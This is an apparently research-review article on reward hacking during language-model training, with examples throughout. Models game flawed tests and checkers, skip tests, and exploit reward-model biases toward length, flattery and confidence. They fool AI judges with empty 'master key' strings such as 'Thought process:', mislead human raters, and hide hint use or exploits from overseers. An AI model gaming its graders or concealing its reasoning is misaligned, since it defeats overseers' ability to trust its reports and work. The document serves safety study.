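The share of reward going to wrong programs did not grow, even in 800-step runs of two other small models. Nine of the 11 most persistent kinds of wrong output were already at least as common among passing programs before any training. These seem to have been ordinary mistakes that the tests failed to catch.

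Yet the flawed tests did sometimes reinforce wrong programs. In about 12% of the Qwen model's groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the larger test set, so all the positive advantage went to wrong programs. One likely reason this effect didn't build up is that each wrong program suited only one problem. In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment, accepted wrong answers also became rarer when each problem had a different one.

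The models could write at most 640 tokens per attempt, which left little room for thinking about the tests. The experiment shows that false positives can persist through training without a small model learning to exploit them. It is much weaker evidence about a large model that reasons at length and might notice that a problem has only three tests.

### Listing labels instead of finding rules

A blind spot that a model can exploit on every task can have a very different effect. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker only tests whether the model's answer gives the right label to each train in the puzzle, so an answer that just lists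 the labels ("train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound" and so on) also passes.

To detect such lists, the researchers gave every train and car a new name and checked the same answer again. A real rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names fails.

GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, gave answers that passed only the first check on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles. This is the source of the 74% in Gupta and Joshi's survey. The full GPT-5 gave one such answer on those puzzles. GPT-5 mini gave none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 in 1,000 puzzles at the medium setting, and more than 80 at the highest.

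Helff and colleagues found none of these answers from models such as GPT-4o that they believe had no reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. This suggests that such training may encourage the shortcut, but OpenAI's models differ in many other ways. Two versions of the open model OLMo-3, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, had this training and also never listed labels. The smaller one solved almost none of the hardest puzzles, so being unable to find the rule is clearly not enough to make a model find the shortcut.

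The training experiment is stronger evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the original checker and the other by the stricter check with new names. In the first run, the rewards from the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the original checker's reward kept rising while the stricter check's levelled off, and by the end they were 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the second run, the two rewards stayed close throughout.

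So the flaw in the checker caused the shortcut to spread, at least in this pair of runs. Unlike the wrong Python programs, listing the labels is a strategy that can be used on every puzzle, so success on one puzzle can make it more common on the others. The two experiments also used different tasks and model sizes, so we can't tell how much of the difference in their results comes from how widely the strategy applies.

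The results also don't show how the models arrived at their answers. Some of GPT-5's answers put the list in the form of a rule by naming individual cars, which Helff and colleagues take as a sign of pressure to hide the shortcut. The answers may also take that form because the prompt calls for a rule. OpenAI doesn't reveal these models' full reasoning, and the paper reports only rewards for the OLMo-3 runs. A model could have worked out that the checker tests only the labels, or it could have picked up a habit of listing them that happened to earn reward.

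## What do reward models, AI judges and human raters get wrong?

Essays and advice have no answer key, so developers grade them with human raters, reward models or AI judges. All three respond partly to style and may favour long, confident or flattering answers. Some AI judges have even accepted answers with no content. Most of these errors reward the same style on nearly every prompt, so a model can exploit them by habitually writing in that style, without reasoning about the grader.

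### How raters' errors get into a reward model

Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The standard formula for fitting these choices, which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) sets out, is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{response 1 preferred}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2).$$

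Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards that the model gives the two responses. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

The formula has no term for why a rater preferred a response. If raters pick a correct answer over a similar wrong one 75% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices exactly scores the correct answer $\ln(0.75/0.25) \approx 1.10$ higher. If, when two answers are equally good, raters also pick the one that is 100 words longer 60% of the time, the model scores the longer answer $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher.

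If the reward model extends this pattern linearly, a wrong answer that is 300 words longer than a correct one scores higher, because it gains 1.22 for its length and loses only 1.10 for being wrong. The raters may never have compared two such answers, and if they had, most of them might have chosen the correct one. These invented numbers illustrate how a mild preference in the data can become a large error in the grader.

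Random mistakes do much less harm. If raters pressed the wrong button in 10% of comparisons, they would pick the correct answer 70% of the time instead of 75%, and its lead would shrink from 1.10 to 0.85, but it would still score higher. Raters' shared preference for length doesn't average out, because the reward model learns it as a feature of good answers.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that raters tend to choose longer responses over shorter ones, and that some of people's apparent preference for trained models shrinks after researchers control for length. Errors can also pass from one model to another. For example, R1's helpfulness reward model was trained on another model's comparisons, so any consistent preference in those comparisons could have ended up in the reward.

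### Length, layout, flattery and confidence

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the preferences of four reward models with those of people, using responses altered to exaggerate one feature at a time. The reward models differed most from people on vagueness and jargon, with miscalibration above 50% on both, and least on structured layouts such as lists, at about 15%. They preferred agreeable responses about as strongly as people did, as one would expect if they had learned this preference from raters. But they preferred jargon and vagueness much more strongly than people did, so training on comparisons can add errors as well as copy those of raters. All four models learned from versions of the same data collection, so other reward models may differ.

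A confident tone can be especially effective at misleading reward models. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of responses, one good and one rewritten to exploit a likely weakness. On average, the models scored the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. When the rewrite removed hedges, one model with 3 billion parameters scored the original higher in only 21.4% of pairs and another with 8 billion in only 40.0%, both below the 50% expected by chance.

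Flattery is less of a problem than it was, but it hasn't disappeared. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often five reward models favoured a response that agreed with the user, both when the user was right and when the user was wrong. All five showed a statistically significant bias towards agreement, but the four newer models did much better than the older one.

A model can exploit most of these biases by writing every answer the same way, with more words, more lists and fewer hedges. Flattery takes slightly more, because the model has to find the user's opinion in the prompt. But "agree with what the user says" is still one rule for every prompt, and the model can follow it without representing a grader. A model could also use explicit knowledge of such biases, like the model that Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game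 Model Organism*. Researchers had deliberately trained that model to exploit reward models and conceal that it was doing so.

Reasoning about the grader could be more useful if the rewarded style kept changing. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one bias redirects training towards others, and that correcting for length is most likely to push a model towards flattery or confidence. A model that reasoned about what the new grader rewarded might switch styles sooner than one that relied on trial and error, though trial and error would probably find the new style too.

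Longer responses can score higher even when the grader is not a reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study of AI judges that scored responses against rubrics, or written lists of criteria. Criteria that gave credit for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer responses met more of them. A model trained on these rubrics could raise its score by covering as many points as it could, which is partly what the rubrics' designers wanted.

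### What happens after long training against a reward model

The classic study of this is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. To avoid collecting huge numbers of human ratings, they let one large reward model stand in for people and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. They then optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and checked how the large one scored the results. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the large model's score with

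$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where $d$ measures how far training has moved the language model from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the score peaks at about 1.8 when $d$ is 4.5 and is back to zero when $d$ reaches 12.2. A developer who watched only the smaller model's score would see steady improvement throughout.

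According to *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models delay the decline but don't prevent it. Later tests in *HARVE* suggest that size is an even less reliable protection, since a reward model with 20 billion parameters did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of rewrite.

Gao and colleagues' design assumes that the large reward model remains a fair measure of quality, and later work also raises doubts about this assumption. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes language models trained against AI judges that reason before giving a score. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters learned patterns that also fooled stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy in this work reached an 89.6% win rate on the creative writing part of a public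 benchmark, where its outputs fooled the judge. If the same patterns fool the stronger judge, the peak and fall in Gao and colleagues' curves may not appear.

Patterns that work on several judges can't depend much on the details of any one judge. Such shared weaknesses may be common. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar errors that their combined votes were worth only about two independent ones. A model that has found one successful style may therefore gain little from working out which judge it faces.

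### Judges that accept a colon

In 2025, many AI judges accepted responses that contained no answer, even though the judges had a reference answer for comparison. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested ten of these responses, which they call "master keys". They included a blank space, a colon, the word "Solution" in four languages and the phrase "Thought process:". The researchers submitted each one as the entire response to questions from five sets covering mathematics and general reasoning.

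| Judge | Average acceptance rate | Highest rate for one response on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, built to check answers | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

All of these judges are now old, and the rates for current ones may be very different.

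Zhao and colleagues noticed that an AI judge was accepting empty responses when one of their training runs failed. They had trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 30,000 questions, using Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. During training, the 7B model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When they gave it 5,000 new questions, 94.26% of its responses were only "Thought Process:" and another 3.00% were only "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these empty responses correct.

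They tentatively suggest that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. This fits another result: when they removed the question from the judge's prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on a set of school arithmetic problems and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics. On general reasoning questions the fall was sometimes much smaller, from 62.3% to 50.1% on one set. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote of five verdicts didn't reliably help, and on the arithmetic problems the rate rose to 95.5%.

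A model can exploit this blind spot without knowing anything about the judge, because the same two words work on most questions. The trained model had also stopped writing any reasoning, about the task or the grader. If a blind spot is large and easy enough to exploit, training can remove reasoning about the grader as well as reasoning about the task.

Graders can also reject correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an AI judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a mathematics test and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A reward model in another study accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A model trained with a grader like the second has more to gain from learning how to present correct work than from getting bad work accepted.

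### Runs that ended in empty answers

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, looked for responses that fool judges and that a model might plausibly write during training. They searched through short strings that each judge itself would be likely to produce, and tested six general-purpose judges on four question sets. In 22 of the 24 combinations, more than 90% of questions had at least one string, from a large pool, that turned a correct rejection into an acceptance.

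That figure is an upper limit, since it counts the best of many strings and lets the string replace the whole response. When added to the end of a wrong solution instead, the strings succeeded at most 23% of the time on the Qwen and Gemma judges, 27.5% on a small Llama judge and 58.1% on Omni-Judge, a specialized mathematics judge. Ordinary text could also work, as when a response containing only the word "Okay" fooled one Qwen judge on 85% of the questions in a mathematics set.

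Li, Wu and Liu then ran GRPO ten times on 500 mathematics problems, with a tiny Qwen model as the policy and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. They did not give the policy any of the strings. In five of the ten runs, the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 of the 8,000 outputs, which they define as a collapse. Across these runs and ten more on arithmetic problems, 88% of the wrongly accepted outputs were empty.

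Gupta and Joshi count a run as a collapse once the judge wrongly accepts 200 of 8,000 outputs. That is only 2.5%, so not every collapsed run went as far as the one that ended in "Thought Process:". The judge wrongly accepted an average of 655 outputs per run, but the median was 168, so a few very bad runs raised the average. The judge's errors seem to have caused the collapses. After the researchers fine-tuned the judge to reject strings like "Thought Process:", none of the ten runs collapsed and the average fell to 42.

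A more capable policy exploited the same judge less. In three runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the judge wrongly accepted 96, 164 and 191 outputs, all below the threshold. This policy could solve more of the problems, so empty answers could add less to its reward.

Testing a judge in advance can miss an error that the policy can exploit during training. General-Verifier accepted at least one of the strings in the search on at most 3.8% of the questions in any set, yet all five training runs that used it as the grader collapsed. When the policy's solution broke off before giving an answer, the judge invented one and approved it, so the policy could exploit the judge just by running out of space.

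### Which blind spot does training find first?

A judge may have a dozen blind spots, and a model in training may never try most of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, predict the first one it will exploit from a quantity they call *exposure*:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f.$$

Suppose each training step has 256 attempts. An empty pattern that appears in 2% of attempts before training, and that the judge accepts 60% of the time, earns about 3.1 rewards per step (256 × 0.02 × 0.6). Another that appears in 0.5% of attempts, and that the judge accepts 90% of the time, earns only about 1.2. Training should find the first pattern sooner, even though the judge accepts the second at a higher rate.

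They tested this in 36 GRPO runs with seven judges. On its own, the model they trained produced only 19 examples of such patterns in 174,760 responses, so for 33 of the runs they first fine-tuned it to produce 14 of the patterns occasionally. The model exploited at least one pattern in 12 runs. The first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12, but the one the judge accepted most often in only six. The three runs without this fine-tuning showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

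A judge's accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the model would exploit it. Of two related judges, the more accurate one (97.9% against 93.3%) accepted the empty patterns more often. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one of three.

Exploitation happened only on hard problems, where an accepted empty answer was often the only success in its group. When it was, its advantage was about 2.6 times what it would have been on easy problems, which agrees with the earlier arithmetic for hard tasks.

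Training can also shift a model from exploiting one of the judge's blind spots to exploiting a bigger one. Lyu and colleagues ran four tests in which the model initially favoured whichever of two patterns the judge accepted less often. It exploited that pattern first every time, but in three of the four tests the other pattern had replaced it by step 300. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, it no longer scores much above the group's average, so a pattern that the judge accepts more often gains the advantage. Ordinary selection is enough to explain this switch, though it might look as if the model were studying the judge.

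Exposure has no term for reasoning about the judge, but such reasoning could still matter by increasing $p$. For example, a model that would almost never answer with a lone bracket by chance might try one after concluding that the judge was careless. Lyu and colleagues increased $p$ by fine-tuning, so their results don't show how often reasoning increases it. They do show that a model can find a judge's weakest points without reasoning about the judge if it already produces the right patterns often enough.

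### Graders that score each step

A *process reward model* scores the individual steps of a solution, which ought to leave less room for empty answers. Tiwari and colleagues tested this by training a small Qwen model on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students. The only reward was the score from a process reward model, and they used two different ones in separate runs.

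One grader, from the Skywork family, estimates the chance that a solution will succeed. The researchers trained a model using the grader's estimate after the last step as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never went above 4%. To find out what the grader was rewarding, the researchers had another model reword the trained model's solutions to 2025 contest problems without changing the mathematics.

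| Solutions to the 2025 problems | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the reward by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that gain, so 43% of it depended on wording. The remaining 57% doesn't mean the mathematics improved, because accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero. The grader's total error was therefore probably much larger than the 43%.

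The other grader, from the Qwen family, looks for the first mistake, and the reward was the lowest score it gave any step of a solution. Within 100 training steps, the model answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistakes, so it earned the full reward of 1.0, while accuracy fell to zero.

Both failures would have been hard to predict. Rewording most ordinary solutions changed their scores by less than 0.1, with both the Qwen grader and a larger version of the Skywork grader. The Qwen grader also resisted strings that the researchers had optimized to raise its score. Training exposed a weakness that both tests had missed, because the model being trained produced outputs that neither test included.

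Giving the same stock sentence for every problem requires no reasoning about the grader. The style that the Skywork grader rewarded also carried over to problems the model hadn't trained on, which suggests a general habit. But both runs used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could solve almost none of the problems. A stronger model would also have earned reward by solving problems honestly, which would have competed with these habits.

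### People with three minutes to decide

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied whether training on human judgements makes wrong answers harder for people to detect. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs.

The researchers used two reward models for the reading questions. One was trained on people's evaluations of similar answers and arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses. For programming, the researchers had too few human evaluations to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the task. This reward correlated better with people's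 verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

Thirty-five people then judged the reading answers, and 10 students judged the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer or ten minutes for each program, earned more for correct verdicts, and didn't know which version of the model they were judging. The false-positive rates below cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

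| Task and training reward | Change in approval | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness hardly improved. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, which made its mistakes harder to see. Its wrong programs could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests, whereas before training they typically failed the first one.

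The results for the reading questions have not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code in a blog post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They report that the reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward correct answers only by accident. The code also cut the passages so short that in 86% to 88% of examples the model being trained couldn't have known the answer. When they corrected these problems for the Chatbot Arena reward model, they found no evidence for the original claim. According to a commenter on the forum version of the critique, Wen has defended the setup as realistic.

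The critics did not rerun the other two settings, though the missing passages cast doubt on both reading results. They accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The programming result is the strongest of the three, and its cause is fairly clear. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

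A general habit of writing code that handles small, simple inputs could explain that result without the model thinking about its evaluators. People usually test programs on such inputs, so the code will get past most evaluators. The model learned this habit from two easy tests per task and never saw the evaluators' own tests. Wen and colleagues suggest instead that models may learn to predict those tests.

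### The flattering version of ChatGPT

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more flattering and more inclined to agree with users. The company began withdrawing the update a few days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

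OpenAI's usual evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery at that stage and released the update anyway. The trial users were the same kind of grader as the people whose judgments the new reward was based on, so their approval was weak evidence that the reward was working as intended.

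OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes. Still, the explanation fits the reward-model results, in which people and reward models favoured agreeable responses to a similar degree. Agreeing with everyone is again a simple habit, and OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that the model was reasoning about ratings.

The episode also shows a limit to the distinction between task-directed and grader-directed reasoning. When users supply the ratings, the person asking for help is also the grader. A model's written reasoning about what the user would like to hear could look the same whether it is aimed at helping, earning a thumbs-up, or both.

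## Can a model exploit blind spots without thinking about the grader?

Reinforcement learning can train a model to exploit blind spots by reflex, without thinking about the grader, much as one would expect from Turner's argument about reward. Training will therefore favour reasoning about the grader only where it earns more reward than both these reflexes and honest work.

### How trial and error installs a reflex

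The model that skips difficult tests can learn to do so without working out how the grader treats skipped tests. Early in training, it works on a program that keeps failing one test, and one of its 16 attempts happens to put `pytest.mark.skip` above that test. Programmers sometimes write this line for good reasons, so the model has seen it before. The testing software reports no failures, and the grader gives a reward of 1. If the other 15 attempts fail, the successful one gets a large advantage. The next time a test keeps failing, the model is a little more likely to write the line, and after enough repetitions it may do so whenever a test looks difficult.

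Most tricks work on some tasks and fail on others. Suppose the grader accepts a trick on a share $u$ of tasks, the model tries it equally often on all of them, and the model's average reward on every task is $V$. Where the trick works, it earns $1-V$ more than average, and where it fails, it earns $V$ less. Before any rescaling, its average advantage is

$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V.$$

A trick that works on 30% of tasks has an average advantage of +0.1 while the model earns an average reward of 0.2, so it spreads. If the model improves to an average reward of 0.5, the same trick has an average advantage of −0.2 and training starts to remove it. Li and colleagues derive a more general threshold, which gives more weight to tasks where the model already produces the response often and to tasks whose updates strongly affect other tasks. They caution that the threshold covers only one of the ways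 training on one task affects another. In one version of their multiplication experiment, the model initially gave the shared wrong answer about equally often on every problem. Training then made that answer rarer, even when the grader accepted it on half of the problems.

A reflex can face a lower threshold if it responds to a cue, such as a test's difficulty. On hard tasks where the model earns a reward of only 0.05, training reinforces skipping a test if that works more than 5% of the time. A habit of skipping only difficult tests can therefore survive even when a habit of skipping every test would not.

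The cue can be fairly subtle. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer simulated users who asked whether a delusional idea was true. Summaries of past conversations showed whether each user trusted AI uncritically or was sceptical of it. The grader rewarded agreement with trusting users and sensible answers to sceptical ones. The model learned to treat the two groups differently, but it rarely explained in its written reasoning why it contradicted some users and not others.

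### Hacks that models do not mention

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as metadata containing an answer, and checked how often reasoning models that used a hint mentioned it. The models mentioned the hint in well under 20% of cases, according to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* reports that reinforcement learning on the final answers raised the disclosure rate at first, but that the rate levelled off at 28% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 20% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

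The researchers also trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and the grader rewarded it. The models learned to pick that answer almost every time. The Decoder reports that they disclosed such hacks less than 2% of the time. Nobody had penalized them for mentioning the hint, so training gave them no obvious incentive to hide it.

A reflex could fully explain this result. The models could apply one rule, "Choose the answer in the metadata", to every question with that kind of hint without knowing who assigns the reward. Their silence is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it.

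One reason is that a simple hack needs no written reasoning, whether or not the model is thinking about its grader. Biddulph and Carroll chose hacks that a model can carry out in a single *forward pass*, the computation that produces one token. They reused the hinted questions, and in another task they asked the model to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then list every possible flaw in its chain. An AI judge graded the whole response, so admitting flaws could lower the reward. In all three settings, models that hacked often mentioned it inconsistently, and generally only in passing. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, also finds, more broadly, that models often reveal their intentions in hacks that need many steps of reasoning but often don't in more direct ones.

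Models can also represent a grader without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite a check of Claude Opus 4.8's activations during training, in which Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled attempts. These included attempts where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

Training can make a model's written reasoning misleading. Anthropic has several times accidentally let its models' written reasoning affect their rewards, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that deliberate misbehaviour could then look like an accident. Later models could partly inherit the misleading style if developers start by training them on earlier models' reasoning.

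### What knowledge of the grader adds

Mallen and Shlegeris argued that a model that reasons about its grader can adapt to a new grader immediately, while a model that relies on narrow habits can't. In 2025, Marks and colleagues built a model that comes close to a test of this claim, and Sheshadri and colleagues later made an open copy of it.

Both groups began by training a model on invented documents about a study of reward models and their biases. The documents described 52 biases, claiming for example that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it ruins the dish, and lower scores to health advice that tells people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on most of these biases but held out five, removing the examples where those five had come up. The resulting models also exploited the held-out biases.

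Practice alone can't easily explain this, because the researchers had tried to remove all practice on those five. The model seems to have learned something like "do what reward models prefer" and combined it with facts it had read. In the open copy, Sheshadri and colleagues found one internal feature that was active both when the model added movie recommendations, needless decimal places or country populations and when it read the documents about the biases. That suggests a shared mechanism, although in the original Llama model the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text.

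Whether the model used the held-out biases more often depended on how it was trained. Sheshadri and colleagues compared two methods on the open copy. Training the model on pairs of responses to prefer the high-reward one over the low-reward one increased its use of both the practised and the held-out biases. Training it to imitate only the high-reward responses increased the practised biases but made the held-out ones rarer than before. The researchers suggest that their filter missed some examples where a held-out bias could have applied but didn't, so imitation taught the model to leave that bias out.

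They also tested biases that were absent from the models' training. Each model read several news articles, one of which described a new preference, such as one for bullet points, and then answered a question about a different article. The researchers compared how often the model followed the preference when the article attributed it to a reward model and when it attributed it to someone else, such as a mathematician. For Marks and colleagues' original model, a version of Claude Haiku, this difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. For the open copy, it grew only slightly, and the uncertainty ranges largely overlapped.

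These models had unusual help from documents that described what graders reward, and some of the open copy's training examples came from a version that was explicitly instructed to maximize its reward-model score. The experiments show that a model can use knowledge of a grader to find new exploits, but they don't show that ordinary training would teach a model to do this.

Practising hacks might produce some of the same flexibility without the documents. Redwood Research trained two models to hack, and Højmark and colleagues then changed what each believed about which harmless coding styles graders prefer. The hack-trained version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted its choice between two styles by 86 percentage points towards the grader's supposed preference, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. A habit of cheating on tests wouldn't by itself produce that shift. The other hack-trained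 model, Kimi K2.5, shifted far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned hacking less deeply.

Explicit reasoning can also find a blind spot in fewer attempts. Biddulph and Carroll compared reinforcement learning with a *prompt optimizer*, in which a strong language model reads another model's attempts and rewards, works out what earns reward, and rewrites that model's instructions. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many attempts to converge. The setup gave explicit reasoning an advantage, because the optimizer was a frontier model that saw every reward and in most runs was told to look for hacks. Reinforcement learning also did better in the end, and in two of the three settings no set of instructions fully matched it.

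### When reasoning earns more than a reflex

The choice between a reflex that is slow to learn and an inference that is quick but requires extra reasoning depends on how many tasks share a blind spot. Suppose $n$ tasks in a training run share one, and exploiting it adds $g$ to the reward on each. The model needs $L$ of those tasks to learn the reflex by trial and error, after which the reflex works every time without extra reasoning. The reflex gains $g(n-L)$ if $n$ is greater than $L$, and nothing otherwise.

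A model that reasons about the grader finds the blind spot on a share $s$ of the tasks from the start, but loses $c$ on every task through the effort. It gains $n(sg-c)$. Where the reflex has time to form, reasoning earns more if

$$\frac{L}{n} > 1 - s + \frac{c}{g}.$$

With $g$ = 0.40 and $c$ = 0.05, as in earlier examples, and $s$ = 0.70, the right side is 0.425. If a reflex takes 1,000 tasks to form, reasoning earns more reward when fewer than about 2,350 tasks share the blind spot.

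| Tasks that share the blind spot | Total gain from the reflex | Total gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,600 | 2,300 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 460 |
| 500 | 0 | 115 |

Reasoning about the grader therefore has the advantage when blind spots are rare or differ from task to task, because $n$ is then small. For the judge that accepted "Thought Process:" on most questions, $n$ is large.

Reasoning also wins when a model could infer an exploit but would almost never stumble on it, because $L$ is then enormous. If an exploit takes four particular steps and the model has a 1 in 100 chance of taking each at random, it would succeed about once in 100 million attempts. According to Højmark and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and used them to extract information about a task's hidden tests. This strategy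 seems too elaborate to find by chance, since it has to respond to what each submission reveals.

The formula assumes that a cue is always available, which sometimes overestimates how well reflexes work. A model can learn "skip the test if it looks hard" because hard tests look alike, but no fixed cue can tell it which of several hidden checks a new environment uses. The formula also underestimates reflexes by assuming that a model can reason well about graders from the first task, although practice on every blind spot can improve that skill.

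A model might also discover an exploit by reasoning about the tests, then repeat it so often that it no longer needs the reasoning. After that, the reasoning only makes the output longer, so training may remove it. A model that exploits the tests by reflex at the end of training may therefore have reasoned about the grader at the beginning.

### Reflexes or flexible reward pursuit?

In 2026, people disagreed about which of these better describes current models. One writer, who used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 almost daily, distinguished *reward-instilled reflexes* from *flexible reward pursuit* by how they respond to evidence. A reflex continues even when the model learns that it no longer serves its original purpose, while flexible pursuit changes with whatever the model currently believes will earn reward.

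The writer illustrated the difference with an imaginary model whose training environments all had the same security hole. The model might learn one command that always let it escape, then keep typing that command on ordinary computers, where the command does nothing. A model that had learned to look for security holes would be much more dangerous, because it would try something else.

According to the writer, nearly all the unwanted effects of training that show up in everyday use are reflexes. The main evidence is Fable's mannered style. Fable could accept that its stock phrases annoyed a particular user and explain accurately why they failed, but it couldn't stop using them. The writer also never saw Sol cheat in daily work, even though METR had recorded a higher cheating rate for Sol than for any other public model in the same test setup. The writer suggests that models pursue reward flexibly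 mostly in settings that look graded. In the writer's informal trials, Claude models chased a numerical score single-mindedly, but used much better judgement when given the same criteria as background reading.

Bronson Schoen, who co-wrote the papers on metagaming and reward-seeking, replied that evidence from many models was making this view harder to hold, and that the writer relied too heavily on personal experience. Other users regularly see models hack in routine coding. Schoen also pointed to the experiments in which changing a model's beliefs about its grader changes its behaviour to match. The writer had also found it remarkable that Sol was so good at software design, which has no answer key, without cheating at it as it did on other tasks. Schoen thought developers probably train design skills directly, using AI judges with written criteria.

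The two positions were closer than they first sounded. The writer already accepted that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, found it plausible that hacking is common in other people's coding work, and presented the effect of settings that look graded as an untested hypothesis. Schoen found it reasonable to claim that reward-seeking is more or less reflexive depending on context, and less common in deployment, but thought the writer had originally implied much more. Schoen also agreed that "metagaming" is a loose concept that needs improvement.

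Others suggested instead that cheating may depend less on whether a task looks graded than on how long the model works unchecked, since training tasks tend to be both graded and unsupervised. Another suggestion was that there is no sharp line to find, because more varied training would make a model's reflexes respond to more features of its surroundings.

Fable's persistent style is weaker evidence for reflexes than it seems. When a user calls a phrase annoying, the model learns about the user, not about the grader that scored it in training. If that grader only checked the text for certain qualities, a model seeking its approval would ignore the complaint, just as a model with a reflex would. The writer recognized that the user's reaction wouldn't affect such a grader's scores, but still took the persistent style as a sign of reflex. An experiment has to change what the model believes about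 the grader to separate the two explanations.

### An experiment that would tell them apart

Researchers could start with a model that often skips difficult tests and make two copies. They would train one copy on realistic documents in which graders count skipped tests as passed, and the other on matching documents in which graders count them as failed. In both sets, users would dislike skipped tests, so that different beliefs about what users want couldn't explain a difference between the copies.

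If the first copy then skipped 40% of difficult tests and the second 38%, the habit would be almost entirely a reflex. If the second skipped only 5%, most of the skipping would depend on beliefs about the grader. A mixed result, such as 40% and 20%, would suggest both contribute.

A second test would use a blind spot that the model had never exploited in training. For example, one copy of the model could be given documents saying that graders favour programs with a certain harmless comment at the top, while a control copy is given documents saying that some other group has this preference. If the first copy added the comment more often, a reflex couldn't explain the difference, because training has never rewarded the comment.

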